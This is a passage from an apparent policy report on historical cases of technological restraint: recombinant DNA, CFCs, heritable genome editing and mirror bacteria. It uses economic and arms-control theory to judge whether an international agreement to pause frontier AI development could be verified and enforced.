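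The organizers had deliberately set aside biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and to lift it. When Harvard planned a P3 laboratory the next year, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted such work for several months and had a panel of residents, including a nurse and a heating-oil dealer, review the risks. The residents let the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards, which suggests that the scientists had less to fear from the public than they thought.

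The narrow agenda probably helped them agree. They could decide which experiments needed an airlock without resolving whether humans should redesign living things, something they would never have agreed on. But the agenda left the question of genetically engineering people for others to settle later.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light.

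DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, with about a quarter of the world market in the late 1970s, according to Dialogue Earth. In a position statement, DuPont explained that it had wanted governments to wait for more research because it expected any damage to be gradual and the science to improve quickly. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 anyway. DuPont had already identified a possible substitute for CFCs in refrigerators, a gas called HFC-134a, and patented a way to make it in 1980. But the substitute cost more, and customers had no reason to buy it while CFCs were legal.

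In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. DuPont supported international limits the next year. American producers also worried that the US government would restrict only them, letting European and Japanese companies take their customers.

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s and gave developing countries an extra ten years. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrial countries up to 1996.

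Even after the Protocol, DuPont was slow to accept that CFCs had to be phased out. In early March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told the US Senate in a letter that the evidence didn't point to a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Later that month, a large panel of scientists reported that ozone was already declining over the Northern Hemisphere too. DuPont then called for a total phase-out and said that the Protocol's 50 percent cut was too weak, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. Smith (1998) says the company lobbied for a stronger treaty from 1986 to 1988, but Heckert's letter makes that hard to accept for most of the period.

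The timing of DuPont's reversal suggests that the science mattered, but money may have mattered too. The company had applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the Protocol, and the head of its Freon division spoke in 1988 of "a billion-pound market". The Greenpeace report *Du Pont* quotes Mostafa Tolba, who had led the United Nations Environment Programme during the negotiations. He said that the industry backed the Protocol because patents no longer protected CFCs, and a worldwide schedule gave every company an equal chance to sell new and more profitable compounds.

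If DuPont alone had stopped making CFCs, its customers would have bought them from someone else. Under a treaty that made every producer stop, those customers would need substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to sell, so stopping might earn it money. Falkner (2005) argues that accounts of the Protocol that focus on governments miss how much companies' control of new technology shaped the rules.

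DuPont had a considerable financial incentive to keep selling CFCs, but not an overwhelming one. The worldwide market was worth $2.7 billion a year, and substitutes for the main uses were still at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. If DuPont held a quarter of that market, its CFC sales would have been about $675 million a year, or around 2 percent of its total 1987 sales of about $30 billion. A company that sold only CFCs would probably have fought a phase-out much harder.

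Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could have made cheap CFCs for everyone else. The Protocol therefore barred its members from buying CFCs from non-members, and later from selling CFCs to non-members or importing certain products containing CFCs from them. The economist Scott Barrett considers these restrictions crucial to holding the agreement together. Non-members lost more trade as more countries joined. China and India objected that rich countries had caused the damage and were asking poor ones to pay for it. In 1990 the members created a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs of switching away from CFCs, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has paid out more than $4 billion. Every country in the United Nations now belongs to the Protocol.

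Each country reports its own production and trade, and the Protocol has no inspectors who can search factories. When Russia missed the 1996 deadline, the other members made it account for its exports, and donors paid to close its plants, which stopped making CFCs in 2000. Smugglers brought large amounts of CFCs into the United States in the mid-1990s, and some went to prison.

The best check on compliance has come from scientists who measure the air. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11, a chemical once common in foam, was falling much more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tons since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam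 makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used readings from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China.

The Chinese government stepped up inspections and closed illegal plants. Global emissions of CFC-11 fell from about 69,000 tons in 2018 to 52,000 in 2019, close to the level before the cheating began. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators account for much of the remaining emissions. But the cheating had gone on for about five years before anyone outside reported it, and scientists never located the rest of the increase, partly because many regions have no monitoring station close enough to detect emissions.

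Countries had phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances by 2010, according to the Centre for Public Impact. In a 2022 assessment for the United Nations, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Of the four technologies, CFCs are the only one that companies were already selling on a large scale when the restraint began, and the one with by far the best measurements of success.

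### Heritable genome editing

Doctors already use gene editing to treat sick people, who don't pass the changes on, but a child born from an edited embryo can pass them to later generations. The organizers of Asilomar had left this subject out, but Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter, helped raise it again in 2015. A new tool called CRISPR had made editing much easier, and Chinese researchers were about to publish the first experiments on human embryos. That December, the organizers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until the procedure was safe and society broadly agreed to it.

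In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed in 2019. The medical case was very weak, since doctors could already prevent a father with HIV from infecting his children by washing his sperm, which He also did. He Jiankui mainly wanted to be the first to do this.

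He Jiankui's university dismissed him in January 2019. That December, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally and fined him three million yuan. It also convicted two of his colleagues. A 2003 regulation had forbidden implanting edited embryos but set no clear punishment. China has since made it a crime, with up to seven years in prison. The punishment seems to have deterred others. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for couples with inherited deafness, but his government called it premature and he did not implant any.

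Heritable gene editing is illegal in 70 countries, according to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026). The United States restricts it partly by barring the Food and Drug Administration from considering requests for trials. Congress has imposed this ban since 2015 and must renew it every year.

Nobody has publicly reported another gene-edited baby since He Jiankui's three, but monitoring is poor. He forged an ethics approval and hid what he was doing from some of the doctors involved. Several American scientists knew or suspected and didn't expose him. His work became public because a journalist found the trial in a public registry, and he wanted to tell people anyway. A clinic that wanted to keep such work secret might well succeed, so the absence of known cases is weaker evidence of restraint than the measurements of CFCs in the air.

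The original form of CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA, which in embryos can cause large unintended changes, including the loss of a whole chromosome. These risks made the technology easy to hold back. Two studies in 2026 used a newer method, base editing, to change single letters in the DNA of embryos much more precisely. Amander Clark, a UCLA biologist who wasn't involved in the studies, told Hunt that six years earlier she had considered editing embryos a "non-starter", but that she now thought it might be possible for treatment in the future.

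Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* lists three American startups that were considering pregnancies with gene-edited embryos in 2025: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Bootstrap was reportedly thinking of running trials in Honduras to avoid American rules, according to *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, an article opposing the practice by the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group. Bootstrap closed after running short of money, and Manhattan closed after its founders fell out. Neither closure shows that a company gave in to the scientific consensus, though the stigma may have made it harder to raise funds.

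Cathy Tie, one of Manhattan's founders, soon started another company, Origin Genomics. It tests editing tools on stem cells it takes from donated embryos, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026). Tie says she is moving slowly and hopes to gather enough evidence to persuade Congress to lift its ban. She argues that if the technology can be made safe, it would be unethical not to pursue it, because it could help hundreds of millions of people.

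Some families badly want embryo editing. NPR met Nicole Ezra, who had most of her large intestine removed at 13 because of an inherited condition that leads to cancer. She and her husband have gone through several rounds of IVF to find an embryo without the mutation. They found one but lost the pregnancy, and they have now invested in Origin and given it three affected embryos. But screening embryos works for many couples with inherited diseases, so the number of people who need editing is much smaller than the number who have a harmful mutation.

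Critics suspect that the larger market is for improving healthy children. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, told NPR that these companies are really in the business of "baby improvement". Tie denies that this is true of Origin. Companies already sell tests that rank embryos by predicted height and IQ, so some parents would probably pay to edit embryos for such traits.

Three scientific and industry groups called in May 2025 for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. They repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). One of the groups represents companies that develop gene therapies for existing patients. A scandal over edited babies could hurt those companies' business, so the call also serves their interests. The biologist Paul Knoepfler also says, in *New human embryo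 editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026), that the science is moving quickly enough to require a temporary moratorium.

So far, most scientists have had little temptation to try heritable genome editing. The method was dangerous, few patients lacked an alternative, and anyone who tried it risked their career. Investment has also been small. Preventive announced about $30 million in funding in the fall of 2025. If base editing proves safe, all these reasons for restraint will weaken. The prohibition will then face its first serious test, and a single country that permits the procedure could attract patients from all the others.

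### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Life almost always uses just one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, and evolution can't produce one in small steps from existing life, but scientists might eventually build one.

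Many biologists were keen to make mirror bacteria. At a workshop in Virginia in February 2019, about 30 scientists and ethicists looked for exciting ideas that the US National Science Foundation could fund, and mirror bacteria were among the favorites. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes. According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), the foundation then awarded $4 million for work toward mirror cells, and China's national science foundation and the European Commission also funded mirror biology. Scientists hoped such bacteria could make long-lasting drugs, because the body breaks down mirror molecules slowly.

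The workshop had no immunologist. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who was studying catastrophic biological risks with a grant from Open Philanthropy, began to worry that the immune system would fail to recognize a mirror germ. In February 2022 he took the idea to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman asked other experts to find a mistake in the idea, and they couldn't. By 2024 Glass and Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the 2019 grant, also had doubts about the work, and Adamala gave up her efforts toward making mirror cells.

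That December, they and 36 others published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), which warned that mirror bacteria might cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, many predators might be unable to digest them, and the bacteria could feed on nutrients that have no handedness. A mirror bacterium engineered to die outside the laboratory would be little safer, because once it existed, someone could fairly easily remove the safeguard.

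They proposed narrow terms. Nobody should try to make mirror bacteria, funders should refuse to support such work, and nobody should produce a complete mirror genome or the full set of mirror proteins a cell needs. They also suggested monitoring purchases of some ingredients. Research on individual mirror molecules, including drugs, would continue without new restrictions.

The response has been quick but mostly voluntary. The Sloan Foundation and several other American funders have said they won't fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms. At a 2025 conference for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, nearly 100 people signed a statement saying that mirror life should not be created unless research convincingly shows it wouldn't pose severe risks. A UNESCO committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium, and in March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international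 guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible.

Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told Ireland he was disappointed that no major scientific body had imposed a moratorium even on work aimed directly at mirror life. The Carnegie Endowment sees a code of conduct and voluntary commitments as steps toward government policy. It has convened an international group to propose rules, and its *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* lists several Chinese scientists and policy experts among the members. The group hasn't finished its recommendations.

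Some scientists doubt the danger of mirror bacteria. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin told Scientific American that a mirror bacterium would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and wouldn't survive well (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). Others point out that some sugars on the surface of ordinary germs already come in both mirror-image forms, and the immune system can recognize them. Fady thinks researchers could test some of this safely by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, without building anything alive.

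Scientists disagree most sharply about how early the research should stop. Adamala would stop before mirror ribosomes, which are mirror versions of the machines that cells use to build proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016. Zhu (2025), whose own research is at stake, argues that a mirror ribosome could greatly speed up the discovery of new drugs, and that a living mirror cell is far beyond present science. His laboratory needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment about 470 amino acids long.

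Zhu proposes waiting to write rules until someone uses parts taken from living cells to assemble an ordinary cell that can reproduce. Nobody has done this yet, and he thinks there will still be time to write rules afterward. His plan works only if scientists have to build a mirror cell from its parts. Adamala and colleagues think scientists might instead convert an ordinary bacterium in stages, which would bypass Zhu's milestone. Zhu replies that there isn't enough evidence that this is feasible. In the RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) favor early action because they expect few reliable warning signs and because treaties and laws take years.

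Kalra and colleagues also recommend that the United States promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. If the warning is right, building mirror bacteria would not protect a country from a rival's and would add another source of danger, so restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. In a prisoner's dilemma, such a promise would be reckless, because holding back alone gives the worst result. A government might see this differently if it thought the bacteria would make a controllable weapon, which Kalra and colleagues list among the reasons someone might try to build them.

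Nobody appears to have defied the warning about mirror bacteria. Kalra and colleagues say that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell, while two of the scientists behind the warning, writing in Think Global Health, know of no one still pursuing mirror bacteria. Both could be true, because several laboratories had that goal before 2024 and may have dropped it since. Most estimates put mirror life 10 to 30 years away, so nobody could have made it by now anyway, and it is too early to call the restraint a success.

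Researchers who had built careers around the idea of mirror bacteria were tempted to make them, and it's to their credit that they argued against their own projects. But they acted before large profits existed. No company sells anything that depends on mirror bacteria, no investor has billions invested in them, and Adamala and colleagues think other methods can supply most of the expected benefits. That may change, and in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass imagines a future drug company that promises to build mirror life safely and asks the public to trust it.

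## What made restraint possible, and does AI meet those conditions?

Three rival naval powers agreed in 1922 to scrap battleships they had already paid for, but in 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree to give up atomic bombs, which only the United States then had. Economists and political scientists have several theories about why some attempts at restraint succeed and others fail, and each suggests a condition to look for in AI.

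### Small groups and private rewards

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that people who share an interest often won't act on it. Suppose all the farmers who grow a crop want a tariff on imports. Each would gain from the tariff whether or not he paid dues to the group lobbying for it, and one farmer's dues would almost never decide whether the tariff passed. If the farmers care only about their own incomes, they keep their money and nobody lobbies.

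Olson (2008), in *Collective Action*, a dictionary entry that sums up his theory, describes two ways a group can overcome the collective action problem. The first is to be small. If two firms dominate an industry, each gets half the benefit of anything it does for both, and each notices what the other does, so they have reason to bargain. In a group of a million, each member gets a millionth of the benefit and nobody notices who helped. The second is to use selective incentives, Olson's term for rewards or punishments that depend on whether a member contributed. Doctors' associations, for example, offer their members journals and insurance.

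Olson also noticed that the member who wants the result most tends to provide it, while the others benefit without contributing. He called this the "exploitation of the great by the small" and found it in military alliances.

The sociologist Pamela Oliver objects that, in practice, larger groups often do more, because they have more resources and more potential contributors. That is encouraging for a public campaign, where a thousand volunteers can make up for a million people who stay home, but less so for a pause in AI development, since a single large developer that keeps going can undo much of what the others achieve.

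The political scientist Elinor Ostrom thought that theorists made people look more helpless than they are. In her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, she points out that the police in the prisoner's dilemma keep the suspects from talking to each other, but people who share a fishery or a forest face no such barrier. Whether they can change their own situation varies from case to case, and she wanted to settle each case with evidence.

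Her colleagues examined 44 groups of inshore fishers and found that 33 had made rules about who could fish and how. In Nepal, farmer-run irrigation systems generally produced more rice, distributed water more fairly and stayed in better repair than government-run ones.

Ostrom and two economists also tested the idea in a laboratory. Groups of eight divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that paid less as the group used it more. The group did best if it put 36 tokens in the shared resource. Theory predicted that selfish players would put in 64, and players who couldn't talk put in even more. Players who could talk face to face did much better, though nothing enforced their promises. Those who also adopted their own system of fines earned 90 percent of the best possible return.

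In a similar experiment in Colombia, people from five villages played under a rule imposed from outside, with a 1-in-16 chance of inspection each round. They overused the resource more than people from five other villages who had no rule but could talk to each other.

Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tend to have clear limits on who may use the resource, a say for users in making the rules, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start low and rise with repeated violations. She found no group that relied on the "grim trigger", a threat popular with theorists, to end cooperation forever after a single violation.

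Elinor Ostrom's evidence is strong for fisheries and canals, but the people who share them meet for years, can usually survive a bad season, and live under a government that at least tolerates their rules. She also found that people who don't know each other and can't talk behave about as badly as pessimists predict. The heads of AI companies know each other and can talk, within the limits of antitrust law. The American and Chinese governments can talk too, but neither can monitor the other's data centers as easily as fishers can watch each other's boats.

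### Making restraint pay

No government stands above countries to enforce their treaties, so in the economist Scott Barrett's view a treaty has to enforce itself. Each country must do better by joining than by staying out, and better by complying than by cheating. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he argued that negotiators should change what countries gain from each choice instead of just asking them for sacrifices. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals did this with trade restrictions and payments to poorer countries. It also could not take effect until countries that used two-thirds of the chemicals had joined, so early joiners didn't risk acting alone.

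Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg reported in 2012 on a game in which everyone in a group lost heavily if the group's total contributions fell short of a threshold. Groups that knew the threshold usually reached it, but groups that knew only the range in which it lay usually fell short. AI presents the same difficulty, since nobody knows at what point a model becomes too dangerous to build.

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out in 1978 how changes in payoffs could make rivals more willing to cooperate. In the assurance game used earlier, a developer that paces while its rival races gets 1 instead of 2, so misplaced trust costs it 1. A developer that races while its rival paces gets 2.5 instead of 3, so misplaced suspicion costs it 0.5. If we call these two losses a and b, pacing is the better choice when the chance that the rival will pace is above

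a / (a + b),

which gives the same two-thirds as before. Catching cheats early makes a smaller. A penalty for racing alone makes b larger, and so does a less valuable prize for winning. If a falls to 0.5 and b rises to 1, the threshold drops to one-third.

Jervis also asked whether a country can tell its rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones, and whether attacking is easier than defending. The situation is most dangerous when the weapons look alike and the attacker has the advantage, because a country arming for its own safety then looks like one preparing to strike.

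AI comes close to this combination in computer security, where the same model can help either attackers or defenders. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect attackers to have the advantage at least for a while, until defenders have repaired the most important systems.

### Inspections that reveal too much

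Rivals could save a great deal of money by agreeing to stay equally strong with fewer weapons, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a country could ease fears of cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere, but the inspectors would learn too much. A visit that shows a base has no banned missiles can also show the visitor how to attack it. An agreement works only if some level of inspection reveals enough to deter cheating without making the inspected country unsafe.

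A simplified version of their model shows how much inspection a deal needs. Suppose that keeping a deal is worth 10 more to a country than the arms race that would follow its collapse, and that having a new weapon is worth 30 more. Building the weapon secretly costs 1 and has a 20 percent chance of succeeding within a year. If it fails, inspectors catch the attempt with probability q and the deal collapses. Otherwise the deal continues. The country's expected payoff from cheating is

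−1 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × (1 − q) × 10 = 13 − 8q.

Keeping the deal is worth 10, so inspectors have to catch at least 37.5 percent of failed attempts. If the chance of success within a year rises to 30 percent, they have to catch about 71 percent. Inspections can therefore work without being perfect, but they have to catch a much larger share of failed attempts when a cheater can win quickly.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several arms races. After the Gulf War, Iraq blocked inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces even though it had given up its banned weapons by 1996. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents on inspection teams, so he had reason to fear inspections. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

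Between the world wars, Britain refused inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how weak it was. Battleships needed no inspectors, because ordinary spies could see them under construction.

Technology can make arms limits easier to verify. Talks on limiting long-range nuclear missiles failed in 1964 but succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made missile silos easy to count. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized it couldn't accept them itself. The negotiators settled on narrower inspections, with a sensor at a Soviet factory that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

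### Eight cases and six conditions

Together, these theories suggest six conditions that should make restraint easier. The table applies them to the weapons agreements and civilian technologies described earlier. "Substitutes" means other ways to get much of what the technology offers.

| | Few actors | Shared fear | Substitutes | Workable verification | Penalties or side payments | Limited prize for cheating | Result |
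|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Battleships (1922)** | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Held until the end of 1936 |
| **Atomic bombs (1946)** | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | No agreement |
| **Nuclear tests in the air (1963)** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | All three original parties complied |
| **Germ weapons (1972)** | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | The Soviet Union cheated |
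| **Recombinant DNA (1974)** | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | A short pause held |
| **CFCs (1987)** | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost complete phase-out |
| **Gene-edited babies (2015)** | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | One known violator |
| **Mirror bacteria (2024)** | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Too early to judge |

Some entries are debatable. The naval powers feared the cost of an arms race more than a catastrophe, and the United States' promise not to strengthen its Pacific bases worked as a side payment to Japan. Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons offered only a limited prize, but the Soviet military evidently disagreed.

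In every case where restraint mostly held, the parties had substitutes for what they gave up and only a limited amount to gain by defecting. Navies could build cruisers, the nuclear powers could test underground, and biologists had other experiments to do. The three agreements that lasted longest against real temptation also had workable verification. Penalties and a small number of actors look less essential. Restraint mostly held under the test ban, which had no penalties, and on embryo editing, which many clinics could have done. The plan to control atomic bombs failed even though it involved few actors.

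AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes three more cases with much larger potential benefits. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but scientists and campaigners have prevented most of the experiments it would need. Several countries have banned nuclear power or regulated it so heavily that it became uneconomic. During the pandemic, drug companies did not speed up vaccine trials by deliberately infecting volunteers, though doing so might have saved many thousands of lives.

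AI Impacts attributes much of this restraint to social norms backed by regulation. Regulators are also blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good. A few prominent scientists can have a large effect early on. Research on cooling the planet was close to taboo until the editor of a leading climate journal wrote about it, and within two years the number of papers grew more than twentyfold.

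These cases may not show that people can resist an enormous prize. AI Impacts' own main doubt is that the benefits would have gone to the public at large, and it isn't clear how much any company could have kept. Restraint seems to depend on how much a would-be cheater stands to gain, and AI companies expect to keep a large share of the value they create.

The table can't show that any of these conditions causes restraint. Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of six conditions, and the conditions overlap, since a good substitute also makes cheating less rewarding. Knowing that people passed up a prize also makes it tempting to call the prize small.

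The choice of cases is also a problem. AI Impacts' list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by design leaves out the many cases in which people tried to hold back and failed. In 1899, for example, governments agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, aircraft looked much more useful, and France, Germany and several other powers declined to sign.

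The conditions also leave out domestic politics. According to New Books Network, Jane Vaynman argues in her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. That fits the Soviet Union under Gorbachev, and it means a deal that is impossible under one government may become possible under the next.

### A small industry with unequal fears

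Frontier AI has few developers. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article, counts twelve leading companies. It puts about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States, 15 percent in China and 5 percent in the European Union. Two governments could therefore reach an agreement covering about nine-tenths of that capacity, which by Olson's reasoning is close to the best case for collective action.

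The United States would have to restrain the most computing power, while countries without frontier developers would get the added safety without giving anything up. American officials could reasonably complain about this, but Olson's theory suggests that a deal is still possible if the largest party gains enough from it.

Fear of catastrophe is less evenly shared in the case of AI. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who had published at top AI conferences. In it, 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI better than humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. But the American and Chinese governments have not acted as if they believed such figures. In the ozone case, by contrast, governments agreed on the danger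 before they agreed on a phase-out.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of two rival states racing toward AGI. In the model, a state that expects to suffer from the disaster it might cause has some reason not to cheat. But even a shared fear of disaster does much less to deter a state that cheats only to reach AGI first, and stopping that state requires a good chance of detection.

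AI companies would have partial substitutes for the work they gave up. They could sell and improve applications of existing models, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow narrow systems such as self-driving cars. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes that companies shift resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI faster. But a company whose customers switch to whichever model is best would sacrifice much more by giving up the next model than biologists did in 1974, when the experiments they postponed were a small part of their careers.

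Penalties and side payments are possible but mostly unused. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. They suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and European Union members could require AI companies to accept safety tests and independent audits in exchange for access to their combined markets. This would be a selective incentive in Olson's sense, similar to the trade restrictions that helped the Montreal Protocol.

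Access to chips is an obvious thing to offer China in return for accepting a pause that freezes the American lead. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the United States might not need to ban chip sales to whole countries if it could check how buyers used the chips.

### What an agreement would have to check

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is one of the most detailed so far. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The 2025 version would put a council led by the United States and China in charge and could last for decades.

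The agreement would set limits by the total number of calculations used to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ would be illegal, training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and anything smaller would be unrestricted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the agreement would forbid anyone from training another model on that scale.

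Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips, and governments would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored building. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small illegal cluster would make little progress.

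That protection weakens as methods improve. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² a little over four years from now, and 16 chips could finish it in about two weeks. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, a single invention that most language models now use, may have equaled about two years of ordinary progress.

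The draft therefore restricts research too. Scher and colleagues admit this is normally a bad idea, but think a limit on chips alone would fail. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, and would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The Soviet germ weapons program is a reason for caution, since its workforce was at least that large and it stayed largely hidden until defectors described it.

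Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country's declared computing was what the country says it was, and that there was no undeclared computing, either in known data centers or in hidden ones. The report describes six ways to gather evidence:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
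- protection and rewards for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary spying

The methods that rely on people could start fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to remain easy to evade until researchers solve a long list of problems.

The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe is severe for AI. A data center may hold military work, customers' private data and model files worth billions of dollars to a thief, and an inspector with free access could steal any of it. The devices that Baker and colleagues propose would work much like the sensor at the Soviet missile factory, analyzing activity without revealing the model itself. Dual use makes agreement harder. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how states that want to limit a military technology also want to keep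 its civilian benefits. This conflict is sharper for AI than for battleships, because hundreds of millions of people use AI and battleships have almost no civilian use.

RAND adds that a country can't prove to a rival what it doesn't know about its own companies. The United States is poorly prepared on this measure. No federal law requires developers to report safety incidents, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. The government's main AI testing center has $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has nearly $90 million. China has more power over its companies, but according to the article, it divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack the technical skill to judge the most advanced models.

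### Would anyone catch a secret project in time?

Skeptics doubt that inspectors could find a hidden project before it succeeded. A government could split a large training run among several small data centers, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns, or disguise training as ordinary service to customers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes devices that would make it possible to prove how chips have been used, but concedes that they reveal nothing about data centers without them, so a race between governments could continue in secret.

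The historical record partly supports the skeptics. Outsiders took years to expose the illegal production of CFC-11 and the Soviet germ weapons program. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An inspection system that took years to find a cheater would be far too slow to protect a six-month lead.

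A secret project would also have handicaps, since it would need chips that suppliers couldn't trace, a great deal of electricity and staff who kept quiet. With a tenth of the chips, a training run that normally takes three months would take two and a half years unless the methods improved, which would give inspectors and potential whistleblowers more time to expose it. So the skeptics' case is much stronger if better methods keep reducing the number of chips a cheater needs, and weaker if an agreement stops that research early.

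Timing also matters because the threat of later punishment is part of what makes states comply in RAND's model. As AGI comes to seem close, states expect to have less time to punish a cheater, so even reliable detection deters less. RAND suggests rules that would tie what a country gets after AGI arrives to how it behaved before. For example, countries could agree to deny a cheater some of the economic benefits. However, a country with an overwhelming advantage might ignore such a rule.

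The draft agreement faces a similar deadline. Scher and colleagues designed it to stop anyone from training dangerous models. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments also have to control who runs it and for what purpose, which requires far more intrusive checks. That point may be near, if the companies described in *Pacing the Frontier* are right about their own progress.

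### The size of the prize

AI seems to differ most from the successful cases in the size of the potential rewards. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, whereas advanced AI is almost the entire business of OpenAI, which a share sale in October 2025 valued at $500 billion. Governments also see AI as a source of military power. No technology in the table combined commercial and strategic rewards on this scale.

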